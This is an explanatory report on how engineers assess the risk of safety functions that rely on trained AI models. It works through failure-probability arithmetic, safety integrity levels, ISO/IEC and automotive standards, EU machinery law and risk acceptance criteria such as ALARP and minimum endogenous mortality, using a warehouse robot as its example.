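# Assessing the risk of safety functions that use AI

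## The basic ideas of safety functions, risk and failure

A safety function is the part of a system that detects a dangerous situation and brings the system to a safe state, or keeps it there. Emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, interlocks on machine guards and railway signals perform safety functions. Engineers once built the logic of such functions from relays, and later from programmable controllers. Some now use trained models, such as neural networks, for part of the work. These models learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A safety function that uses one is an AI safety function. Before it goes into service, somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is harder than for a relay because the model has no full specification and will sometimes produce a wrong output.

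When a half-tonne warehouse robot carries shelves along aisles where people also walk, its moving mass is a hazard, which means a potential source of harm. The harm could be a crushed foot or a broken leg, but it occurs only if someone steps into the robot's path. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the usual definition of safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Under this definition, a system can be safe even though some risk always remains.

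The robot's safety function is a chain of three parts: a camera or scanner that detects the person, a controller that decides whether to stop, and a brake. Engineers have to specify what the chain must do and how reliably it must do it. The overview of functional safety by the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2022), gives the example of a pressure vessel with a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and must do so reliably enough to cut the risk by a factor of 150. For the robot, the first requirement might be "stop before contact whenever a person stands in the path". The required reliability comes from the risk assessment.

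### Risk reduction as arithmetic

Suppose that without the stopping function the robot would seriously injure someone once in five years, and that the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The risk reduction factor is the first frequency divided by the second, (1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000. The function may therefore fail at most one in 2,000 of the times it is needed, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Lundteigen uses these figures for an overpressured tank and shows that two measures can provide the reduction together. If the function fails one in 100 times and a second measure fails one in 20, the combined factor is also 100 × 20 = 2,000, provided that a fault in one does not affect the other.

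The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that a safety function fails to act when needed. It suits functions that are needed less than once a year on average. For hardware, the PFD depends heavily on testing. If a sensor fails unnoticed once in 100 years and is tested every year, each failure stays hidden for half a year on average. The sensor is therefore out of action for 0.5 years in every 100, which gives a PFD of 0.005.

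In a busy warehouse, people cross the robot's path several times an hour. If the brake failed, someone would be in the robot's way within minutes, so injuries would occur about as often as brake failures. For functions in frequent or continuous use, engineers therefore measure the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). If the robot runs 4,000 hours a year, one injury in 10,000 years is one in 40 million operating hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

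IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts both measures into four safety integrity levels (SIL). The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

| SIL | PFD (less than one demand a year) | PFH (frequent or continuous use) | Risk reduction factor for rare demands |
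|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | above 10, up to 100 |

Both robot calculations fall in SIL 3. A function may fail less often than the lower limits for SIL 4, but under the standard no engineer can claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, so a camera on its own does not have one in this sense.

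### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure, such as a worn brake or a cracked solder joint, occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, such as an error in the specification or the code, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can eliminate it. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, found the definition of random hardware failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory, which is a random failure without any wear.

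All software failures are systematic. Code does not wear out, and a program that fails on one input will fail on that input every time. The standard assigns no failure probability to systematic faults. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the certification company exida, the committee counted only random failures in the probability calculation because it reasoned that a design change could fix a systematic fault permanently. It is also hard in practice to work out a failure rate for bugs, as a manufacturer could for valves by observing a thousand identical ones, because known bugs should be removed and unknown ones cannot be counted.

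The standard instead demands rigour in development, and more of it at each higher SIL. Lundteigen reproduces some of the standard's tables, in which, for instance, systematic checking of error-prone parts of a programming language has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4, meaning that a developer who omits it must explain why. A SIL therefore specifies both a band of failure probability and a set of required methods, and developers who meet the probability target must still use the methods.

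Civil aviation follows the same policy. Aircraft hardware receives a numerical failure budget, while the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require more rigorous development where a failure would be more severe (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, NASA Ames Research Center).

Evidence from accidents supports the emphasis on process. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents published by the British Health and Safety Executive. The primary cause was faulty specification in 44% and design and implementation in another 15%. More than 60% of the failures were already in the system before it entered service. The sample is small and covers only chemical plants and machinery, but calculations from component failure rates would not have identified most of the failures.

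Specialists still disagree about leaving out the probability. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, confirms that the omission is deliberate. A component instead receives a "systematic capability", a qualitative grade of its suitability for a function of a given SIL.

### Why a trained model strains the division

Software failures can be systematic and still be open to statistical analysis. A program always fails on the same inputs, but if a random process delivers those inputs, the failures also occur at random. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter in the book that Ladkin (2017) announced in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, uses this argument to reject some engineers' conclusion that statistics has no part in analysing systematic failures.

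The argument applies with full force to a trained model. Once training has ended and the model no longer changes, it is deterministic: the same image of the same aisle always yields the same output. Yet nobody controls which image comes next. Some fraction of the images that reach the robot's camera will be ones that the model gets wrong, and that fraction is a probability of failure. Pai writes it as a sum over all possible inputs x:

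P(failure) = Σ P(x) · w(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. All the chance sits in P(x). (For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.)

Suppose a warehouse robot's model misses a person in 1 of 10,000 encounters in ordinary light and in 1 of 50 when low sun shines into the camera. In a hall where glare affects 0.5% of encounters, the overall probability of a miss is 0.995 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.02, or about 0.0002. If the same robot is used in a hall with large west-facing doors, where glare affects 10% of encounters, the probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.0021. The model is the same, but the probability of a miss is about ten times higher because glare is more common.

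A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. A model's error rate depends on this profile, so a test result holds only for the profile used in the test. The software researcher Derek Jones asked on a mailing list for safety engineers whether anyone can know the profile. Bishop (2017), in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, answered that it is possible in highly constrained cases. His example was the protection system of a nuclear plant, where a safety analysis already quantifies how often each kind of demand arises. Warehouses are much less constrained than reactors, and city streets are even less constrained than warehouses.

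Engineers narrow the problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, as Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. The profile adds how often each condition in the domain occurs. Two sites within the domain can still have different profiles, as the two warehouses do. A single site's profile can also change over the years, so Pai ties any failure probability to a period over which the distribution of inputs is likely to stay stable.

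The number for a model also differs in kind from the PFD of a sensor. IEC 61508 defines PFD in terms of unavailability, roughly the share of time a device cannot act. A model that misses a person is available but gives the wrong answer. Ladkin's chapter concludes that, under a strict reading of this definition, software that restarts between demands is never unavailable, so its average PFD is zero however often it errs. A note to the definition does include failures caused by the demand itself, so the difference between the two numbers may be smaller. Pai cites work that already uses PFD to describe neural-network classifiers. An assessment of an AI safety function needs the wider sense of PFD, the probability of not acting when called on. Whichever definition is used, a yearly test lets a technician find and replace a dead sensor, but no periodic test restores a model, because nothing in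 it has decayed.

A model that is used often must have a very low probability of failure each time. If the robot had to stop for someone five times an hour and every miss led to an injury, the probability of a miss could be at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter to meet the earlier target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Developers of AI safety functions can rely only partly on the rigour they use for other software. Lundteigen points out that a trained model's specification is implicit in its training data, and that reviewers cannot check its code as they check conventional code. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions. The idea of a permanent fix also suits trained models poorly, because retraining a model on the images it got wrong changes its answers to other images, some of which may have been right. So each error behaves like a systematic failure, but many errors together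 behave like random failures. Pai accepts this and enters the model's errors next to the random hardware failures in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. He acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice.

### Insufficiencies, false alarms and two kinds of uncertainty

If the robot's camera cable breaks, the system has a fault. If the cable, camera and computer all work but the model misses a person in glare, the system has a functional insufficiency, meaning that the function is not capable enough even though no part is broken. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. Werling and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 alone is not enough because it is based on the principle that developers resolve every error they find, which no perception system can achieve. In their example, a system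 must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate the person to within 1 metre along the road. Intensive testing will always find cases that violate this requirement, and improving the system makes them rarer but cannot eliminate them. They also object to having two separate frameworks, since the same chain of detection and braking must be free of faults and perform well enough.

The effect of an error matters as much as its cause. A dangerous failure stops the safety function from acting when it is needed, such as when a robot keeps driving toward a person. A false alarm makes the function act when it is not needed, such as when the robot brakes for a shadow. False alarms are mostly harmless for a slow robot, but a car that brakes hard for an imaginary object may be hit from behind. A developer can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, by changing how much evidence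 the model needs before it reports a person, so a low miss rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Dangerous model failures are also easy to overlook in the analysis. Pai examined an earlier safety assessment of an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The assessment's fault tree treated a missing warning as equivalent to the loss of the warning function. But a warning can fail to appear while every part of the system is running normally, and self-checks for broken parts will not detect this.

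All of these figures involve two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance, such as whether a person steps out in the next minute or whether the brakes fail today. Collecting data does not make either event less likely. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. Both apply to a single sensor. Werling and colleagues imagine one that has detected all 1,000 representative pedestrians in a test. Whether it will miss the next one is a matter of chance, with some fixed probability, but that probability is unknown, and 1,000 successes do not prove that it is zero. By averaging over the values that are still possible given the data, they calculate a probability of 1 in 1,002 that the sensor will miss the next pedestrian. For a sensor that missed one pedestrian in the same test, the probability is 2 in 1,002.

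The two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart, and Werling and colleagues do not think much depends on the distinction, since probability theory combines both in the same estimate of risk. But developers can use it to understand what testing can achieve. Testing the robot in another 10,000 encounters would give a more precise estimate of its miss rate but would not lower that rate.

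## What safety standards and EU law require when a safety function uses AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 deals with artificial intelligence in one line of a table of software methods. That line lists "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as NR ("not recommended") at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Engineers usually take this as a ban on AI in safety functions. On that reading, a warehouse robot whose stopping function needs SIL 3 could not use a neural network to detect people.

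Braband, of the rail company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, read the line more narrowly in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). An explanatory note in another part of the standard describes AI systems that forecast faults from trends, correct them and support maintenance, using rules that engineers derive from the specification and check against it. The next line of the table gives the same mark to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. Either technique could make a control system's reaction to its own faults unpredictable. A network that recognises people does not react to faults, so on this reading it is a feature of the control system.

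The note's wording supports their reading, because it refers to rules that come straight from a specification, which are close to the opposite of a trained model. But their reading only removes an obstacle. The 2010 edition still has no methods for developing software that learns from data.

### Charging the model's errors to the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe therefore propose their own method. An engineer determines a SIL by asking what happens if the control system fails, regardless of how it works inside, so an AI safety function can receive its SIL in the same way as any other. The calculation to show that the function meets its SIL is different. For conventional software, it counts only hardware failures. But training a model is a form of statistics, like fitting a line to points, and some probability of error always remains, so Braband and Schäbe would assign part of the permitted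 rate of dangerous failures to the algorithm.

If a robot may fail dangerously at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, and its camera, controller and brake hardware account for 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of that, the model may cause at most 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. If the robot has to stop for someone five times an hour, the model may miss at most 2 in a billion of those people. Braband and Schäbe give no rule for dividing the allowed failure rate between hardware and model.

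The developer also needs to know the model's actual error probability. Braband and Schäbe calculate one for a very simple classifier, which sorts objects into "left" and "right" according to one measured value X. It answers "left" if X is at most some threshold z. If the values for left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and spread σ, the probability of wrongly calling a left object "right" is

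α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With m = 0, σ = 1 and z = 4, α is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. In practice the classifier has to learn m and σ from a sample, and small mistakes matter. If the true spread is 1.1 instead of 1, α rises to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times as much. The calculation therefore needs confidence bounds on the learned values.

Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true distributions are known to be normal. Nobody knows the true distributions for camera images. A developer also cannot simply count the errors on the training data, since one misclassified point may represent a whole region of similar inputs that the model would also get wrong. Most of the work in their assessment is checking the model against proven theory or other models, as an assessor would check a train's braking curve. They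 accept that this becomes harder as models become more flexible. The proposal includes a neural network's errors in the risk calculation, as Pai's fault trees do for aircraft, but it does not explain how to measure them.

### Classes of technology and levels of use

How well existing methods work depends on the kind of model and on its role in the system. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, classifies AI in safety systems along these two lines. It describes methods and risks but imposes no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) starts from the observation that mature safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. The classification, which also appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition, has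 six usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-relevant system, and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-relevant system, but cannot make decisions automatically (for example, diagnostics) |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot make decisions automatically |
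| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it |

The other axis has three technology classes. AI belongs to class I if developers can build and review it under existing safety standards. It belongs to class II if those standards are not sufficient but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It belongs to class III if no such methods are known.

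A single component can contain parts from different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software and fall in class I, while the network itself is more likely to fall in class II or III. The class depends largely on whether engineers can understand the model's parameters. A linear function with a few coefficients learned from data can be in class I if engineers can analyse and verify the coefficients. The parameters of a neural network are often too complex for this.

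At levels A1 to C, class I technology can follow existing standards and class II technology needs additional requirements. For class III, no adequate way to reduce the risk was known when the report was written. At level D, existing standards suffice for every class because the AI cannot influence the safety function. A model may keep learning in operation only at level D.

Three systems in the same warehouse would fall in different places:

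- **A network that detects people and triggers the brake** is at level A1. It is in class II if the developer can find methods that reduce the risk enough, and otherwise in class III.
- **A linear formula that estimates brake wear from stopping distances** and alerts a technician is at level A2. If engineers can check its coefficients against the physics of braking, it is in class I. Its importance still varies from system to system, since the formula may be the only check that would reveal a failing brake or one of several.
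- **A learned route planner that keeps robots out of crowded aisles** is at level C, because it changes how often the safety function has to act. A neural planner would probably be in class II or III.

The route planner can affect safety indirectly. Suppose the safety calculation assumes that each robot meets five people an hour, and a planning error raises this to twenty. The detector will then miss four times as many people, even though it is as good as before. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text assigns AI to level C if it provides extra risk reduction and its failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A developer who wants to treat the planner this way should show that the detector and brake are good enough without it.

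For class II, the report divides the development of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data (which includes training), and processing inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, then methods for achieving them, and finally acceptance criteria. For the detector, a desirable property of the data might be coverage of low sun, with a minimum number of images of people in glare as the acceptance criterion. An overall argument then has to connect these criteria to the acceptable level of risk for the whole system.

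Whether a network belongs in class II or class III depends partly on the result of the assessment, although developers would like to know the class at the start. A network belongs in class II only if additional methods achieve "the necessary risk reduction", and the purpose of the assessment is to find out whether they do. The same network could be in class II where it has to reduce risk by a factor of 10 and in class III where the factor is 2,000.

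### The third edition of IEC 61508

The committee behind IEC 61508 has adopted the three classes for its third edition, which should appear in early 2027. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms together with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III algorithms. Engineers can still use SILs for the hardware that runs a class III network, but this does not make the network acceptable.

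The change to the first part of the standard is modest. The list of revisions in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) mentions AI as a clarification of scope, with references to external guidance. The detailed requirements for class II have to come from TS 22440. It covers the same subject as TR 5469, as BSI confirms, but its first part contains requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists what these requirements cover, including processes, methods and architectures, and says that developers should use them together with an applicable safety standard. The document also covers conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, such as a simple laser scanner that stops a robot steered by a neural network.

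TS 22440 is at an earlier stage than the new edition of IEC 61508, which relies on it. DIN lists the first part as a project. The third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The new edition of IEC 61508 may therefore come out before its class II requirements are final. In December 2026, the developer of a class II detector has a published standard that advises against AI, a technical report without requirements, and drafts.

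### Three standards for cars

Car manufacturers use ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Under ISO 26262, developers start from the specification of the intended function and assume that it is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If nobody has specified that an automated car should slow down for bad road surfaces, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, so an analysis under ISO 26262 will not lead to protection against it. ISO 21448 covers such cases because developers who follow it also examine whether the intended behaviour is itself safe. They put more emphasis on driving scenarios and revise the function in repeated cycles, which continue after release with data from the road.

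ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to machine learning by shifting the focus from the program code to the training data and the tools. ISO may soon replace the document with a series. ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals from February for a first part on definitions and concepts and a second on general requirements.

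Werling and colleagues argue that all three documents leave out a crucial step. Once a manufacturer has decided how many injuries per hour of driving are acceptable, someone must work out how often the pedestrian detector may miss a person. ISO 26262 offers little help because it requires developers to resolve every error. ISO 21448 recommends breaking the vehicle-level target down into component requirements, but it is vague about how and only mentions the statistical methods needed. ISO/PAS 8800 starts with an error rate for the AI component and assumes that developers have already derived it under the other two standards.

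The omission matters less when a driver is watching the road. A lane-keeping system could cause a crash by steering violently, but a simple limit on the steering force prevents this without any AI. The driver can correct the milder errors that remain. A manufacturer might then accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, which it can verify by test driving. From Level 3 of automation upward, drivers may take their eyes off the road and cannot be relied on to correct errors immediately. The detector then has to be far more reliable, and verifying that by test driving alone would take a large fleet many years.

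Werling and colleagues stand to benefit from this criticism, since their paper presents BMW's own framework as a solution. But Braband and Schäbe's proposal has the same gap.

### Machinery law in the European Union

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. From 20 January 2027, the EU's main law for industrial machines will be the Machinery Regulation (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023). It covers warehouse robots but excludes cars and aircraft, which have their own legislation. Its definition of a safety component expressly includes software if it is sold separately and its failure would endanger people.

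For most machinery, manufacturers can assess conformity with the law themselves. For six categories they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments. Two of the six concern machine learning, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) sets out:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions; and
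- machinery with built-in systems of this kind that the manufacturer does not sell separately.

A company that sells a person detector to robot makers could fall into the first category. A robot maker that trains its own detector could fall into the second. In that case, the notified body would have to assess only the detection system, not the whole robot.

Whether either company needs a notified body depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which Article 3 of the Regulation does not define. The term could cover only models that go on learning after they enter service (the narrow reading), or any model whose behaviour emerged from training, even if its parameters never change again (the broad reading). The word "evolving" suggests continuing change, which supports the narrow reading. The criteria for compulsory outside assessment give some support to the broad reading, because they include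 uncertainty in risk assessment methods for new technologies, and this uncertainty is considerable even for neural networks that no longer learn.

Under the narrow reading, notified bodies would be responsible for systems that continue to learn in operation, while manufacturers could assess frozen networks on their own. This would be odd, because TR 5469 allows learning in operation only where the AI cannot affect the safety function, and it offers no accepted method for assessing systems that continue to learn. Most of the detectors that developers could realistically justify under TR 5469 would be frozen. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before building its schedule around self-assessment.

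### What remains of the AI Act for machinery

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally placed a second set of duties on many of the same products. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if, among other things, they serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Their providers must meet requirements including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A robot maker could have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation for the same detector.

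The EU changed this with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. It also moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so most of the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

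The Commission must instead write health and safety requirements for AI systems classified as high-risk into the Machinery Regulation itself. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), it "shall adopt" delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to do this. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that this amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. In other sectors the AI Act still applies, but the Commission may limit it where a product law already has similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

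Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the Commission has until August 2028 to transfer the safeguards. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because there is no record. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but they point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk category.

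The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will still apply to machinery from January 2027, but duties specific to AI could be missing for more than 18 months. The gap would be widest for a frozen neural network under the narrow reading of "self-evolving". Its manufacturer would not need a notified body and, until the Commission acts, would have no AI-specific requirements to meet.

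## How safe is safe enough

The calculations for the warehouse robot used an assumed tolerable risk of one serious injury in 10,000 years. Neither IEC 61508 nor the Machinery Regulation gives such a figure, so somebody has to choose it. A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for making that choice. Several criteria are in use, and for the same robot they can give limits that differ by a factor of several hundred.

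### ALARP and its two limits

British law has long required employers to do what is "reasonably practicable" for safety, a rule engineers call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), and *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the British Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reproduces the judgment. The owner of a workplace must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". A measure that costs slightly more than its benefit is worth is therefore still compulsory.

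The rule has no ceiling. If every further measure were ruinously expensive, a company could leave a large risk in place and still comply. HSE proposed a ceiling in a document on the risks of nuclear power, which HSE first published in February 1988 after a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a planned reactor. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later applied the same framework to other industries, with three regions:

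- **Unacceptable:** a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. Except in special circumstances, no benefit justifies it.
- **Tolerable:** a risk between the upper limit and 1 in a million. People may run it for the sake of a benefit, provided that it is as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** a risk below 1 in a million. HSE would not usually demand more, although the legal duty to take reasonable measures remains.

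HSE describes these numbers as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. The farming figure was about a thirteenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers. A robot maker that shows only that its product stays below this limit has therefore shown very little, and nearly all the pressure to improve comes from the ALARP duty.

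### Minimum endogenous mortality

European railway engineers also have a criterion that sets a single numerical limit on risk. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) takes it from the railway standard EN 50126. The criterion starts from the minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which is a person's yearly risk of dying at the age when that risk is lowest, about 10. A new technical system may add at most one-twentieth of the MEM to anyone's yearly risk, because people are exposed to several technical systems at once. With recent German mortality rates, the limit is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year. The standard used rates from the 1980s, and the limit falls as a population becomes healthier.

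Because these limits apply to a person and a PFH applies to a machine, an engineer has to know how many people and machines share the space to convert one into the other. Suppose that 50 people work in a hall with 10 robots, that each robot runs 4,000 hours a year, and that everyone is equally exposed. Under MEM, the robots may cause at most 50 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ deaths a year. Divided by 40,000 robot-hours, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for each robot.

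| Criterion | Deaths per person per year | Deaths per robot-hour in this hall |
|---|---|---|
| HSE upper limit for workers | 10⁻³ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| HSE upper limit for the public | 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MEM | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| HSE "broadly acceptable" | 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ |

MEM is 400 times stricter than HSE's upper limit for workers. That limit is only the point at which an activity has to stop, so the comparison makes HSE look a little more lenient than it is, but it still shows how much the required level of safety depends on the choice of criterion.

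### At least as good as what exists

A third approach avoids absolute numbers. Under the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), a new system must be, overall, at least as safe as comparable existing ones. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) traces the principle to French railway law and describes a similar rule for medical devices in the United States, where the maker of a new device must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

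The EU's compulsory method for assessing changes to railways also includes comparison with a similar system as one of three routes, alongside following codes of practice and estimating the risk explicitly. Van Veen (2014) observes in *Is it safe enough?* that the whole method assumes the current situation is safe. This is reasonable for a mature railway, but where the existing system is dangerous, as road traffic is, the same assumption allows its replacement to be just as dangerous.

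Aviation regulators instead limit how often each kind of failure may occur, with stricter limits for failures whose worst credible effect is more severe. According to Pai, a failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour, and the warning system for taxiing aircraft fell into this class. For large aeroplanes, the certification guidance also sets limits of 10⁻⁵ for major, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures.

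Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from the safety record of existing aircraft. Serious accidents had been occurring about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. An engineer who applies 10⁻⁹ to each failure of a robot that has only three possible fatal failures is therefore setting a much stricter overall standard than aviation's original 10⁻⁷.

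### Positive risk balance

For automated cars, the obvious existing system to compare against is a human driver. Junietz and colleagues quote an ethics commission of the German transport ministry, which concluded that licensing is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This requirement is called a positive risk balance. It differs from GAMAB because the reference includes people as well as machinery, and because the new system must be better than the reference, not just equally good.

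BMW's framework turns the idea into an inequality. For each level of injury, Werling and colleagues require that

k · λ(system) < λ(human)

where λ is the average number of injuries per hour of driving at that level or worse, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. In their illustration, accident statistics show 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours of manual driving. The human rate for severe injuries and deaths together is (140 + 10)/10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. They chose the figures for clarity, not realism, and do not give a value for k. With k = 2, the limits would be:

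| Injury level | Human cases in 10⁹ hours | Human rate per hour | Limit for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight or worse | 900 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe or fatal | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fatal | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The system must pass at every level of severity, so a large drop in bruises cannot make up for extra deaths. With a single weighted total, it could. Junietz and colleagues note that no standard set of weights exists, and they treat a fatal accident as ten times as bad as one with severe injuries. On that scale, the human drivers' 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths score 240. A system that caused 20 severe injuries and 20 deaths would score 220 and pass, despite causing twice as many deaths.

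Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and that the system cannot prevent. This is sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic jam cannot prevent a lorry from hitting it from behind. But the figures for human drivers must leave out the same kind of collision. If they include every crash, the baseline is too high and the system looks safer than it is.

### A fixed limit and ALARP together

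Safety researchers have proposed that developers of AI safety functions should satisfy both ALARP and a fixed limit derived from MEM or a positive risk balance. The fixed limit rules out functions that satisfy ALARP but are still too dangerous. For example, a traffic-sign classifier that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best that anyone can reasonably build, but a car that relied on it would regularly ignore other drivers' right of way. ALARP is needed as well because a fixed limit alone gives developers no reason to keep reducing risk once they have met it. Machine learning improves so quickly that a much safer model might soon cost very little more.

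The proposal's example is a mobile robot that must recognise whether a person has seen it and is letting it go first. The dangerous error is to detect a signal to go first when the person has given none. If engineers plot the probability of this error against the money spent on reducing it, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. The fixed limit is a horizontal line on this graph. ALARP corresponds to a slope, because developers must keep spending until the improvement from another euro is too small to justify spending it.

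Suppose the error probability starts at 0.8% and each further €100,000 halves it. The first four steps then remove 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 percentage points. Suppose also that €100,000 is a reasonable price for any step that removes at least 0.1 points. ALARP then requires three steps, which reduce the error probability to 0.1% for €300,000. If the fixed limit is 0.2%, the developer meets it after two steps, but ALARP still requires the third. If the limit is 0.02%, the developer must take six steps and spend €600,000, although ALARP alone would require only three. The developer may question whether the product is worth building at that price, but it cannot use the cost as a reason to miss the limit.

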